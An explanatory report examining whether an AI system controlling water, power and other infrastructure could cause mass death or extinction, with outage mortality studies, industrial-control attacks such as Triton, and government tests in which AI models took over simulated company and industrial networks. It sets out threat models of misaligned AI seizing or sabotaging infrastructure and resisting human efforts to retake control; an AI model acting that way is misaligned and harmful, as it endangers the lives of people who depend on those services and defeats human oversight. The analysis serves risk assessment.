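# Could AI Control of Critical Infrastructure Cause Mass Death or Human Extinction?

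## What the argument says and what its terms mean

Most people in industrial countries depend on large technical systems for water, electricity, food, fuel and medical care, and computers run much of the equipment. Some AI researchers argue that an advanced AI system could come to control that equipment, and that very large numbers of people, perhaps everyone, would die as a result. After researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned publicly in September 2026 that AI might kill off humanity, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) listed a massive cyberattack on infrastructure as one way this could happen, alongside biological and chemical weapons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a more general point in his book *Superintelligence*, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes. He argued that people need many local resources to stay alive, so a powerful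 AI that put those resources to other uses could quickly drive humanity extinct.

The argument is hard to assess when stated this loosely. "Control", "life support" and "doom" each have more than one meaning, and a claim may be true under only some of those meanings.

### A town's water supply

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger a population, such as electricity, water, food supply, fuel, communications and health care. The 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, from the US government's standards institute, NIST, gives the broader official American list of sixteen sectors, which includes commercial facilities and the defense industry. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves, turbines and breakers. Unlike a fault in an office computer that produces a wrong water bill, a fault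 in operational technology might cause physical damage directly, such as a burst water main.

Some towns pump treated water up into a tower and let gravity carry it to the taps. A sensor in the tower measures the water level and sends the reading to a controller, a small industrial computer in the pump house. The controller's program compares the reading with a set point, say four meters. When the level drops below four meters, the controller sends a signal that starts the pump, and when the tower is full, it stops the pump. This whole circuit runs day and night with nobody watching. Engineers call it a control loop, and they call the pump motor an actuator, meaning a part that acts on the physical world.

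A server in a control room across town collects readings from the tower and the pump house at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples) and displays them on a screen. An operator can use the screen to change the set point, start a pump or respond to an alarm. Many such sites also have a remote connection so that a technician can diagnose a fault from home.

The town's controller works locally, so a broken link to the control room does not necessarily stop the water. If the controller fails, a worker can drive to the pump house and run the pump by hand. This is an example of manual fallback, which means running equipment by hand, or with simple local controls, when people cannot trust its computers. NIST advises designers to provide for manual fallback and to plan how a system will step down from full automation to none, but a given utility may not have followed this advice.

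Suppose an intruder steals the technician's password and logs in through the remote connection. The intruder now has access, which means being inside a system. With access alone, they can read tank levels and copy diagrams, but the town's water runs as before.

Disruption means stopping the system. The intruder might shut off the pump, or jam the link so that the operators can neither see the equipment nor command it. NIST calls these two conditions "loss of view" and "loss of control". In AI literature, "loss of control" has a different meaning, which is that people can no longer correct, restrain or stop an AI system. Loss of control in NIST's sense can happen without any AI, for example when somebody digs through a waterworks' cable.

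Control is much more demanding. It means steering a system to chosen states while keeping others from doing so. An intruder with control could raise the dose of a treatment chemical, move the alarm threshold so that no alarm sounds, and feed normal-looking readings to the operator's screen. NIST lists altered commands, altered alarm thresholds and false readings among the incidents that operators should expect. To keep others from steering, the intruder must also lock the operators out and stop workers who come to the pump house from running the equipment by hand. A stolen password is evidence of access, but it doesn't show that the thief could stop the pump, let alone keep it stopped while a repair crew tries to restart it.

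An AI system could gain control through intrusion or delegation. Intrusion means hacking to gain access or control without permission. Delegation means that people give the AI system authority to run something. For example, a town might buy software to manage its pumps more cheaply, and the software would have legitimate access to everything from the first day.

The town's pumps also need electricity, and the electricity grid needs communications. In one example from NIST, a microwave link fails and a power company can no longer monitor its network. A large generator goes offline, and the imbalance leads to a blackout that affects water treatment, wastewater, refineries and pipelines.

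### Life support and the three outcomes

In the narrow sense, a life-support system is a machine that keeps a patient or a crew alive, such as a ventilator or a submarine's air supply. In the broad sense, it is the infrastructure without which most people would die. Much of the term's persuasive force in the broad sense comes from its association with the narrow one. But a patient may die within minutes if a ventilator is switched off, while residents of a town whose water pump is switched off can still use the water in the tower, then bottled water, rain or a river, or leave town. How many of them would survive a long outage is an empirical question, and calling the infrastructure "life support" does not answer it.

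This report also distinguishes three outcomes. Mass death is the death of a large share of a country's or the world's people. There is no standard threshold, so figures from different studies may not be comparable. The Black Death, which may have killed a third of Europe's people, would qualify under almost any threshold, and Europe recovered. Disempowerment is a lasting state in which humans survive but no longer decide their own future. Extinction is the death of every human being.

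*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a catastrophe that killed billions would still not be extinction if anyone survived. A RAND researcher writing in Scientific American likewise refused to count a global catastrophe or a societal collapse as extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki use a slightly different set of endpoints: extinction, permanent disempowerment, and an irreversible collapse of civilization, in which people survive but can never rebuild. They leave out mass death because survivors might recover.

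Disempowerment can happen without any deaths. An AI system could run every waterworks in the country flawlessly, along with everything else of importance, and people would still have lost their say over the future if nobody could ever remove it or change its instructions.

Axios notes that some people who estimate the probability of "doom" mean only human extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Two experts who both answer "20 percent" may therefore be forecasting different things.

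### The argument in five premises

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Many people would die if essential services failed for long.
2. An AI system could come to control those services, by intrusion or by delegation.
3. It would use or neglect them in ways that kill.
4. People could not take control back in time.
5. For the extinction version only: nobody would survive, and the AI could carry on without people.

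Premises 1 to 4 imply mass death at most, however confident one is in each of them. Premises 2, 3 and 4 together describe a long failure of essential services that people cannot end, and premise 1 is that such a failure would kill many people. To reach extinction, the argument also needs a reason why people who have their own wells, or who live on remote islands or in regions that never had a grid, would die too. The first half of premise 5 provides that reason. The second half is needed because power stations and chip factories currently depend on human workers. An AI that killed those workers before it could replace them might fail along with the grid and leave survivors to rebuild.

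Premise 2 is about what could happen, so premises 1 to 4 support only the claim that an AI *could* cause mass death. To predict that an AI will do so, we would need probabilities, which the premises do not include.

Scale is easier to get wrong. All the premises must refer to the same services, over the same area, for the same length of time. Somebody might support premise 1 with an estimate of deaths after a year without electricity across a continent, and premise 2 with an afternoon-long break-in at one town's pump house. Both pieces of evidence could be sound, but together they wouldn't prove the argument's conclusion, because neither shows that an AI could keep control of a continent's grid for a year.

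In premise 4, "in time" means in time to prevent the deaths. People might retake the waterworks after six months, but by then there would have been mass death without lasting disempowerment. If premises 2 and 4 hold permanently and across society but premise 3 is false, people would be disempowered even if nobody died. Evidence that people are losing control of AI systems is therefore relevant to premise 4, but it is only weak evidence about whether those systems would kill.

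Sienicki and Sienicki write down the arithmetic that connects catastrophe to what follows it. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe brought about through AI, and let Q be the probability of avoiding a given permanent endpoint once C has happened. The probability that both the catastrophe and the endpoint occur is then

P(C) × (1 − Q).

For extinction, premises 1 to 4 bear on P(C) and premise 5 bears on 1 − Q. As an illustration, if the catastrophe had a probability of 10 percent and some humans would survive 99 out of 100 such catastrophes, the risk of extinction by this route would be 0.1 percent. Doubling the probability of catastrophe would double the extinction risk, which would still be a hundredth of the risk of catastrophe. The formula leaves out endpoints reached without a catastrophe, such as gradual disempowerment, and Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term for those.

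*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) analyzes a shorter argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. That form is useful for organizing the general debate, but for infrastructure its second premise combines too many claims, covering the deaths, the AI's behavior, the failure of the human response and the absence of survivors.

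### An AI acting on its own and an AI as a weapon

Axios reports that experts worry about two broad paths to catastrophe: people weaponizing extremely powerful AI and people losing control of it. On the water supply, the two can look the same from the control room. A criminal group might direct an AI system to find the technician's password and shut off the pump, and it does, or the AI system might stop the pump without anyone asking it to, while pursuing a goal of its own.

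In the second case, the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. An AI can be misaligned without being conscious or hating anyone. For example, a system instructed to cut the town's electricity bill might let the water tower run nearly dry every night because nobody told it to keep water in reserve for the fire brigade.

What each premise requires depends on whether people use AI as a weapon or the AI acts on its own. If people use it as a weapon, premise 3 needs no theory of AI goals, because the attackers already intend to kill. Premise 4 then concerns human enemies, whom a government can deter, arrest or bargain with, and premise 5 becomes harder to believe because most attackers would want to survive. If the AI acts on its own, the argument depends much more on premise 3, and an attack that human hackers carried out with AI assistance is no evidence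 for that premise. Such an attack is relevant to premise 2, but the useful comparison is with what the same hackers could have done without AI.

Many versions of the autonomous case assume superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Premise 2 could be true without it. A mediocre system could control the town's water if the town handed it the controls. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about narrow systems in critical roles, and add that this does not show such systems could cause extinction.

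### The conditions in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*

The paper by Sienicki and Sienicki, a preprint from October 2026, is one of the more detailed recent attempts to list what an AI catastrophe would require. Mikołaj Sienicki is at the Polish-Japanese Academy of Information Technology in Warsaw. Krzysztof Sienicki gives his affiliation as "NIS", in the Polish town of Podkowa Leśna. In the pair's earlier paper, *Beyond the Wavefunction* (2025), the initials stand for a Chair of Theoretical Physics of Naturally Intelligent Systems. That paper is about reconstructing quantum mechanics rather than AI safety. The 2026 paper reports no experiment, and its equations contain no measured values. Sienicki and Sienicki state that they offer neither calibrated probabilities nor an empirically validated chain of events, and they disclose that they used ChatGPT for language editing, formatting and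 references. Several of the paper's distinctions are good, but it sorts concepts and is not evidence that any premise is true.

Sienicki and Sienicki examine five properties of an AI that acts on its own and one property of its surroundings. The table applies these six properties to the town and matches them to the premises. This report added the examples and the matching.

| Condition | On the water supply | Premise |
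|---|---|---|
| Capability | The AI can work out how the pumps and controllers operate | 2 |
| Autonomy | It changes settings all night with nobody approving each step | 2 |
| Access | It has a password, a software connection, or an operator who follows its advice | 2 |
| Persistence | Its activity continues for days and builds on earlier results | 4 |
| Strategic competence | It anticipates what the repair crew will do and adapts | 4 |
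| Weak safeguards | Nobody monitors the changes, and the manual switch no longer works | 2 and 4 |

The table has no row for premises 1, 3 or 5. The paper treats misaligned behavior, which corresponds roughly to premise 3, as a separate variable. It covers premises 1 and 5 in its discussion of infrastructure and recovery, which distinguishes common-mode failure from propagation. In common-mode failure, one weakness brings down many services under similar conditions, as when a hundred towns have bought the same faulty controller. In propagation, the failure of one service causes another to fail, as when a grid failure stops the pumps. Either could produce a wide outage, but the paper argues that neither establishes a permanent endpoint without a further account of why people could not survive or rebuild.

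They also give an illustrative sequence of barriers that would have to fail: technical alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention, and finally preservation or recovery. This sequence is closer to the numbered argument. A failure of alignment makes premise 3 possible, failures of evaluation, containment and governance make premise 2 possible, and a failure of intervention is premise 4. The last barrier does not match premise 5, because recovery can fail while people remain alive and premise 5 requires that nobody survives.

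The one real disagreement is about form. The numbered argument needs all its premises, whereas Sienicki and Sienicki insist that their six conditions are not a checklist, because a single action could have lasting effects without any persistence or strategy behind it. That is a fair objection to a narrow reading of premise 4. If an AI system wrecked every large pump in a country in one night and then shut itself down, people would have control of the pump houses by morning but still have no water. "Take control back" in that premise therefore has to include getting the equipment working again.

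## How many people die when essential services fail

Premise 1 is that many people would die if essential services failed for long. It doesn't depend on AI, and most of the evidence comes from a hurricane, a winter storm, a war, a blackout on a mild spring day and ransomware attacks on hospitals.

### What kills people, and how soon

The first deaths come within hours after the power fails. People who depend on a ventilator or an oxygen machine at home can die when its battery runs out. Others die from carbon monoxide or fire after running a generator indoors or cooking over a flame in a closed room. Officials reported eight deaths after the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, and Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, attribute four of them to such causes. Dialysis patients start to die within days, because most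 of them need treatment several times a week.

Heat or cold kills over one or more days. Texas officially attributed 246 deaths to the winter storm of February 2021. According to Insurance Journal's *Texas Officials Revise Death Count of 2021 Winter Storm to 246* (2022), 161 of those people died of hypothermia, most of them aged 60 or older. Another 25 died when existing illnesses got worse, for example because dialysis or oxygen stopped, and 19 died of carbon monoxide poisoning.

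Unsafe water kills more slowly. When pumps and treatment works stop, people drink what they can find, but diarrheal disease takes time to spread. The disease mainly kills small children. Medicines run out over a similar period because most patients have some at home, though insulin can spoil sooner in a warm refrigerator. *The impact of Hurricane Maria on individuals living with non-communicable disease* describes how damaged roads, loss of refrigeration and fuel shortages combined to keep people with chronic illnesses from getting their drugs after the hurricane struck Puerto Rico in 2017.

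Deaths from hunger come last because homes, shops and warehouses hold food, and a healthy adult can live for weeks without eating. Hunger caused few of the deaths that researchers have measured in modern blackouts, because food kept arriving from outside the affected areas.

### How one failure causes the next

Water supply depends on electricity. When New York lost power in August 2003, water pumps stopped in buildings of more than six floors, and elevators stopped too, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. Residents on the upper floors had no water and no easy way down to fetch it.

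Texas burns natural gas to make electricity and uses electricity to produce and move natural gas, so a shortage of one can worsen a shortage of the other. Backup generators help only until they need more diesel. In Puerto Rico, dialysis centers seem to have run short of generator fuel, clean water and working telephones at the same time, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*.

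All these services also need staff, who can be absent even where the power is still on. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* (Downer, Holland and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 percent of long-stay residents in Texas nursing homes saw a clinician during the week of the storm, compared with 30 percent the week after. Visits fell in homes with and without outages, probably because of the icy roads.

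### Puerto Rico and Texas

Hurricane Maria crossed Puerto Rico on September 20, 2017, and destroyed the island's electric grid. A month later, 9 of the 68 hospitals had power again. Most residents waited more than 200 days for power to return. The average outage lasted 84 days, according to *Energy, Poverty, and Health in Climate Change*.

The first official death count for Hurricane Maria was 64. A study commissioned by the Puerto Rican government raised it to 2,975, and a later review of the competing estimates arrived at 3,000 to 3,500 deaths between September 2017 and early spring 2018, as *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* recounts. An earlier survey had put the toll at 4,645. The gap between 64 and 3,000 is mostly due to method. The low count included only deaths that a doctor had connected to the hurricane. The higher figures are estimates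 of excess deaths, meaning the number of people who died minus the number expected to die based on earlier years. Excess deaths include, for example, a heart patient whose ambulance came too late and whose death certificate would not mention the storm. They also include any additional deaths caused by other events on the island in those months.

It is hard to say how much of the toll came from the outage, because no similar island had the same wind but kept its electricity. Wind and floods kill mainly in the first days, so deaths that continue long afterward suggest that lost services caused much of the toll. Health workers interviewed for *The impact of Hurricane Maria on Puerto Rico's health system* described long interruptions in care. The paper attributes 3,052 deaths in part to the outage and the lack of a disaster plan, but that part could be almost any share of the total.

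Texas offers a better comparison. *Changing sensitivity to cold weather in Texas power demand* reports that about 12 million people there lost power over five days. State officials used death certificates, reporting forms and checks on informal reports to count 246 deaths (The Texas Tribune, 2022). BuzzFeed News (2021) instead used federal counts of weekly deaths since 2015 to estimate 702 excess deaths in the week ending February 20, with a range of 426 to 978. KUT (2021), an Austin radio station, reported that BuzzFeed's analysis found no spike in deaths in neighboring states that the storm hit hard but that had no widespread outages. That is fairly strong evidence that the outage killed people who would have survived the cold alone, although Texas may also have been less prepared for cold than its neighbors.

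Downer and colleagues compared nursing homes within Texas, following 45,439 long-stay residents in 1,174 homes, 231 of which had reported losing power or water. Weekly mortality was falling in both groups at the time, mainly because COVID-19 vaccines had arrived. It fell by 0.28 percentage points in homes without outages but by only 0.15 points in homes with them. The difference of 0.13 points amounts to roughly 40 additional deaths among about 8,000 residents over four weeks. For homes that lost both power and water, the difference was 0.60 points. The effect of losing only one was too small to distinguish from chance.

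Both groups of homes went through the same weather, so this design mostly separates the effect of the outage from that of the storm. But the homes reported their own outages without saying how long they lasted, and deaths due to late vaccination could be mistaken for deaths due to the outage. The analysis also leaves out the storm week and the week after it, so it doesn't count anyone who froze to death then. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* also found higher mortality in Florida nursing homes that lost power after Hurricane Irma, by about 25 percent after seven days and about 10 percent after thirty.

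### A blackout without a storm

On April 28, 2025, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity for about ten hours. The weather was mild and neither country was at war. Konstantinoudis and Riou trained a statistical model on daily deaths from 2010 to 2024, adjusting for temperature, holidays and the pandemic, and used it to predict how many people would have died that week without the blackout.

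Spain had 167 more deaths than predicted (plausible range 28 to 300) over the day of the blackout and the next two days. Women aged 85 and over made up most of the excess. The researchers found no clear effect in Portugal. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated 147 excess deaths using Spain's monitoring system, with a range that included zero.

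Over the full week, the estimate of excess deaths in Spain fell to 72, and its uncertainty range included zero. One explanation is what epidemiologists call harvesting, in which very frail people die a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, so fewer die later in the week. These deaths are real, but they are a poor guide to how a longer outage would affect healthy people.

The August 2003 blackout in New York caused about 90 excess deaths, a rise of 28 percent, according to *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*. The city had about eight million residents.

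### Iraq after 1991

Blackouts in rich countries provide little evidence about the effects of unsafe water, because treatment usually resumes before disease spreads. The case people cite is Iraq, which coalition forces attacked in January 1991. *A Novel Method for Verifying War Mortality while Estimating Iraqi Deaths* reports an estimate of $170 billion in damage to the country's infrastructure. Child malnutrition and disease followed. *Public health education* reports a study of 1,881 small children at a health center in Mosul, in which 30 percent suffered from wasting. The researcher attributed this to water-borne disease and a shortage of basic food.

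Estimates of how many Iraqi children died because of the war and sanctions differ widely. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* cites two of them. One team estimated 380,000 to 480,000 excess deaths among children under five between 1991 and 1998, while another estimated no more than 68,000 between 1991 and 1996. The two extra years cannot explain a gap that large. In 2017, the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli argued that the Iraqi government had rigged the 1999 survey behind the highest figures.

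Even a reliable total for Iraq would combine deaths from bombing, damaged waterworks, poverty and a trade embargo. *Violent conflict and breastfeeding* cites an estimate of 345,000 to 529,000 child deaths between 1991 and 2002, which those who made it attributed mostly to the sanctions. An embargo also stops a country from buying spare parts for its pumps, which makes the causes harder to separate. Iraq's experience supports the claim that broken water systems and scarce food kill children over months and years, but it does not provide a death rate for a power cut.

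### Hospitals without their computers

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organization's computers and demand payment to unlock them. An attacked hospital keeps its electricity and staff, so researchers can isolate the effects of losing its information systems better than they can after a storm.

In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay matched 74 ransomware attacks on 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to records from Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people. They compared patients who were already in a hospital when the attack began with patients in other hospitals in the same state, and subtracted the difference between the two groups of hospitals in the weeks before the attack. Mortality among the patients in attacked hospitals rose by 0.77 percentage points, or about 21 percent, a result just short of the usual threshold for statistical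 significance. When they used hospitals attacked later as the comparison, the rise was 1.2 points, or 36 percent. The version that the team published in 2026 gives a rise of 34 to 38 percent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

The rise of a third amounts to about one additional death per hundred patients, because fewer than 4 in 100 of these patients would normally have died in the hospital. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by McGlave and colleagues of 69 to 76 additional deaths among Medicare patients over six years, or about one a month. McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some of the patients who died may already have been close to death, or the data may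 have been too limited to show a lasting effect.

The toll stayed low partly because nearby hospitals were still working. Patient numbers at attacked hospitals fell by 17 to 25 percent in the first week, and neighboring hospitals took in nearly all of the displaced emergency patients without a measurable rise in mortality. In one attack described by Straw and colleagues, however, the share of cardiac arrest patients at nearby hospitals who survived in good neurological condition fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent. The American data include no attack on every hospital in a region, which would leave patients without a nearby alternative. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came closer, infecting more than 80 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. Yet *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found no significant change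 in total activity across the service that week, although admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6 percent.

### Would 90 percent of Americans die?

None of these cases came close to killing a large share of a population. People who discuss deaths on that scale usually cite the claim that up to 90 percent of Americans would be dead after a year without electricity.

The claim that an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) attack could kill 90 percent of Americans comes from a novel. An EMP is a burst of energy from a nuclear weapon exploding high above the ground, and it can wreck electronics and power equipment. At a House Armed Services Committee hearing on EMP on July 10, 2008, Representative Roscoe Bartlett said he had read an advance copy of William Forstchen's *One Second After*, a story about life after such an attack. "At the end of the year, 90 percent of our population is dead," he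 said, according to the transcript quoted in The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*. In a longer extract from High Frontier (2016), a missile-defense advocacy group, he adds that only 25,000 people are left in New York City. The National Interest presents the exchange as a warning that up to 90 percent could perish, and attributes it to the witness, William Graham, who chaired the congressional commission on EMP.

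People later repeated the figure without mentioning the novel. Peter Pry, who had worked for the commission, said in written testimony to the US House of Representatives (2014) that a solar storm or an EMP attack could "kill 9 of 10 Americans through starvation, disease, and societal collapse." According to Power Magazine, James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told a Senate committee that there were two estimates, two-thirds and 90 percent, and cited the commission's 2008 report. Weiss and Weiss looked for the calculation in *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019) and found no published model behind the figure and no primary source that they could validate.

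The figure comes from a poor source but could still be right. Lowell Wood, a physicist on the commission, came closest to explaining how. He said that without refrigeration or transportation, the country would be left with what it had in the 1880s, and most Americans would die. The 1880 census counted about 50 million people, roughly a sixth of the 2008 population. If the land could again feed only that many, five in six people would starve.

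This is a guess about how many people a country can feed, and it leaves out many factors that could raise or lower the number. Modern Americans have better seeds than the farmers of 1880, as well as stored grain and diesel, and other countries might send food. But they have few draft animals and few people who know how to use them. The guess also doesn't explain why the deaths would all come within a year.

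The claim also assumes that the whole country stays without power for that year. Weiss and Weiss collect several forecasts for an extreme solar storm. In one consultant's simulation, 130 million Americans lost power. A report for Lloyd's, the insurance market, estimated that 20 to 40 million people were at risk of outages lasting up to one or two years, while the utilities' own reliability organization expected only a brief disturbance. In a newer model, from *A Comparative Multi-Hazard Risk Assessment of the US High-Voltage Transmission Network* (2026), a storm of a strength expected once in 250 years affects substations that serve about 5.8 million people. None of these forecasts covers the whole country. An attacker who chose the targets could do more damage than a solar storm. Weiss and Weiss report an official finding that losing nine critical transformers, in the right combination,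 could black out the country from coast to coast. How long such a blackout would last depends on repairs and replacements, which are part of premise 4.

So the 90 percent figure is not evidence for premise 1. A year-long nationwide outage could well kill millions of people, but nobody has shown how many would die.

### Harvests without industry

The research on food is better. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) examines what would happen to the world's harvests if electricity failed everywhere, a scenario it calls global catastrophic infrastructure loss. The cause could be solar storms, nuclear explosions, a pandemic or cyberattacks. The researchers modeled how yields of corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, which supply 57 percent of the calories people eat, depend on fertilizer, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil across a fine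 grid of the world's farmland. They then used the model to predict yields without the industrial inputs.

They assume that farmers still have fuel in the first year, because diesel stocks total 147,000 kilotons of oil equivalent and agriculture uses about 111,000 a year. Fertilizer drops to about a tenth of its usual level, because factories stop and only the surplus remains, and irrigation with electric pumps stops. Average yields fall by 15 percent for soybeans, 30 percent for corn, 32 percent for rice and 37 percent for wheat. From the second year, the stocks are gone and the losses reach 35 to 48 percent. North America and Oceania lose the most, at almost 48 percent, and Africa loses the least because its farms use fewer industrial inputs. In some places the loss reaches 75 percent.

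The study assumes that people slaughter most of their livestock and change to a mostly vegan diet, keeping one head of cattle for every five hectares to pull plows, although modern cattle were not bred for that work. It also assumes that someone rations the remaining fertilizer evenly across the world and that enough transportation survives to bring supplies to farms and food to people. Each of these would be hard to achieve during a worldwide blackout. However, the model does not account for farmers inventing anything new. Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?* quotes a comment that agriculture is not "a command-and-control sector" and that farm households respond to economic incentives.

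The percentages may also be unreliable. The model relies on differences between places, and a region that uses little fertilizer may also have smaller harvests for other reasons related to poverty. The model also predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10 percent without pesticides, which is hard to believe. Moersdorf and colleagues lacked the data to include improved crop varieties, and they think this makes their estimate of the losses too low.

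Most importantly, they model crop yields, not deaths. Much of the world's corn and soybean crop goes to animals, so halving the harvest would not halve the food available to people if they ate the feed. But a good harvest in Iowa would not feed Chicago if nobody could truck it there.

If the first harvest falls by about a third at worst, as these averages suggest, crop losses alone could not starve the claimed 90 percent of people within a year. Deaths on that scale would have to come mainly from a failure to move, process and distribute available food, or from disease and violence, and the model doesn't cover those.

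*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers a scenario in which all farming stops but infrastructure stays intact. In that scenario, large American food reserves give industry time to scale up alternative foods. After a worldwide loss of electricity, the reserves would still exist, but the factories needed to make those foods would be idle.

### An illustration: 50 million people without power

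Suppose a region of 50 million people loses all electricity, in one case for three days and in another for three months. The table scales the measured cases to a region of that size, assuming that deaths rise in proportion to population. The death rates are based on a population of 3.3 million for Puerto Rico and on the 12 million people who lost power for Texas. The figures are excess deaths and include some caused by the weather.

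| Measured case | Length of outage and conditions | Excess deaths per million people | Same rate in a region of 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | About 10 hours, mild weather | 3 | 160 |
| New York City, 2003 | Up to two days, August | 11 | 550 |
| Texas, 2021 | Outages over five days, severe cold | 59 | 2,900 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 84 days on average, after a hurricane | 900 to 1,060 | 45,000 to 53,000 |

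The measured rates suggest that a three-day power outage would kill several hundred people in mild weather and perhaps 3,000 in a hard frost. No source gives a rate for three days without power in mild weather. If deaths rose in proportion to the length of the outage, the Iberian rate would give about 1,100, but they may not. Batteries and generator fuel run out on the second or third day, which would raise the number. It would also be lowered by harvesting, in which some of the people killed early on would otherwise have died soon afterwards. For comparison, García-García and colleagues' figures imply that about 3,500 people die in three ordinary days in Spain, a country of similar size.

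Puerto Rico is the only usable case for a failure lasting three months. Applying its death rate to the region gives about 50,000 deaths, or one person in a thousand. That would be a terrible disaster, but not mass death in the sense of a large share of the population dying. The death rate would have to be about a hundred times Puerto Rico's for a tenth of the region to die.

The figure of 50,000 deaths applies to a long blackout with help from outside, and the toll without that help could be many times higher. Puerto Rico's outage was uneven, and some places had power much sooner than others. The island could also draw on a mainland that still had power. Some dialysis centers brought in generators, water filters and medical supplies from there, and residents could leave. A region of 50 million people would need about fifteen times as much help. If neighboring regions had also lost power,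 it might get none. Untreated water in large cities, shortages of insulin and other drugs, and finally hunger would then become the main causes of death, though they barely appear in the table. None of the measured cases gives a death rate for any of these causes under such conditions.

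## Whether AI could break into infrastructure and control it

An outage would kill millions of people only if it covered a wide area, lasted a long time and left nobody outside it able to help. Premise 2 is that an AI system could gain control of essential services on that scale, either because people hand it the controls or because it breaks in. AI systems can already break into ordinary computer networks, and have done so in tests, on behalf of criminals and, a few times, by accident. There is much less evidence that they could take over a region's pumps and circuit breakers and keep the operators out.

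### From the billing office to the pump

A waterworks has an internet-connected office network for email, billing and staff records. Intruders get in as they would at any company, with a stolen password or through an unpatched software flaw. They can reuse what they learn at one victim on the next, because a water company's billing office runs much the same software as a law firm's.

The control network carries readings and commands between the control room and the pump house. A careful utility allows only a few guarded connections between this network and the office, so an intruder has to find one and get through it. The equipment on the control network is often decades old, uses its own command languages and may stop working when it receives unexpected messages.

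Doing lasting harm is even harder than breaking in. An intruder inside the control network can often send commands easily, but to break equipment that takes months to replace, they need to know which commands will destroy it. They also have to defeat the protections that engineers install against accidents, such as relief valves and breakers that trip automatically. Many dangerous plants also have a separate safety system, whose controllers shut the process down when a pressure or temperature passes its limit.

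In 2017 intruders attacked the safety system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, later known as Triton, worked on one make of safety controller. Its developers had to work out the unpublished language that engineers' computers use to program that controller, then write code that the controller would accept while still operating normally. The intruders managed to load code, but in August 2017 some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, as they were designed to do. The shutdown hurt nobody and led investigators to the malware. FireEye, the security company that first described Triton publicly, judged that the intruders had caused the shutdown by mistake while preparing to do physical damage. The US government later linked the malware to a Russian state research institute.

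Even if Triton had worked perfectly, disabling the plant's safety system would not have caused any damage by itself. The plant would have kept running normally until something pushed the process past its limits. To do that deliberately, the intruders would have needed a second attack and a good understanding of that particular plant. They failed even though they were well funded and had already crossed both networks.

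Some attackers know how to damage the plants they break into. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intruder who used an Israeli food producer's own valves to flood its refrigeration compressors with liquid carbon dioxide. This destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The same article describes ZionSiphon, malware for sabotaging Israeli water plants, which deleted itself because of a mistake in its targeting check. Its developers had also never finished the part that would have changed the water treatment. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky, who reviewed about forty industrial incidents from the second quarter of 2026, called many modern attempts "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

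### How AI systems perform in tests

In tests, some AI models can now reliably take over office networks. Booz Allen, an American defense contractor, ranks models by how well they attack a test network. In an early round, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos took administrator control on every attempt when it started with a stolen employee password. It was also the only model to succeed when starting with nothing. A later update of Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* ranks Claude Opus 5 first. It took full control on every attempt, whether it started with a stolen password or with nothing. AI also helps people with little training carry out attacks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model continued a break-in that a different model had started, which saved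 time and money.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has two simulated networks. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial site, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the first version of Mythos Preview it tested finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts but never finished Cooling Tower. The model got stuck on Cooling Tower's ordinary office computers, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

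A newer version of the same model finished the company range in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, the industrial range that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With so few attempts, the Cooling Tower result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. AISI also made the task easier than a real attack by giving the model initial access, leaving out defenders, and not penalizing the model for setting off alarms. But AISI capped how much computation each attempt could use, and performance was still rising at the cap.

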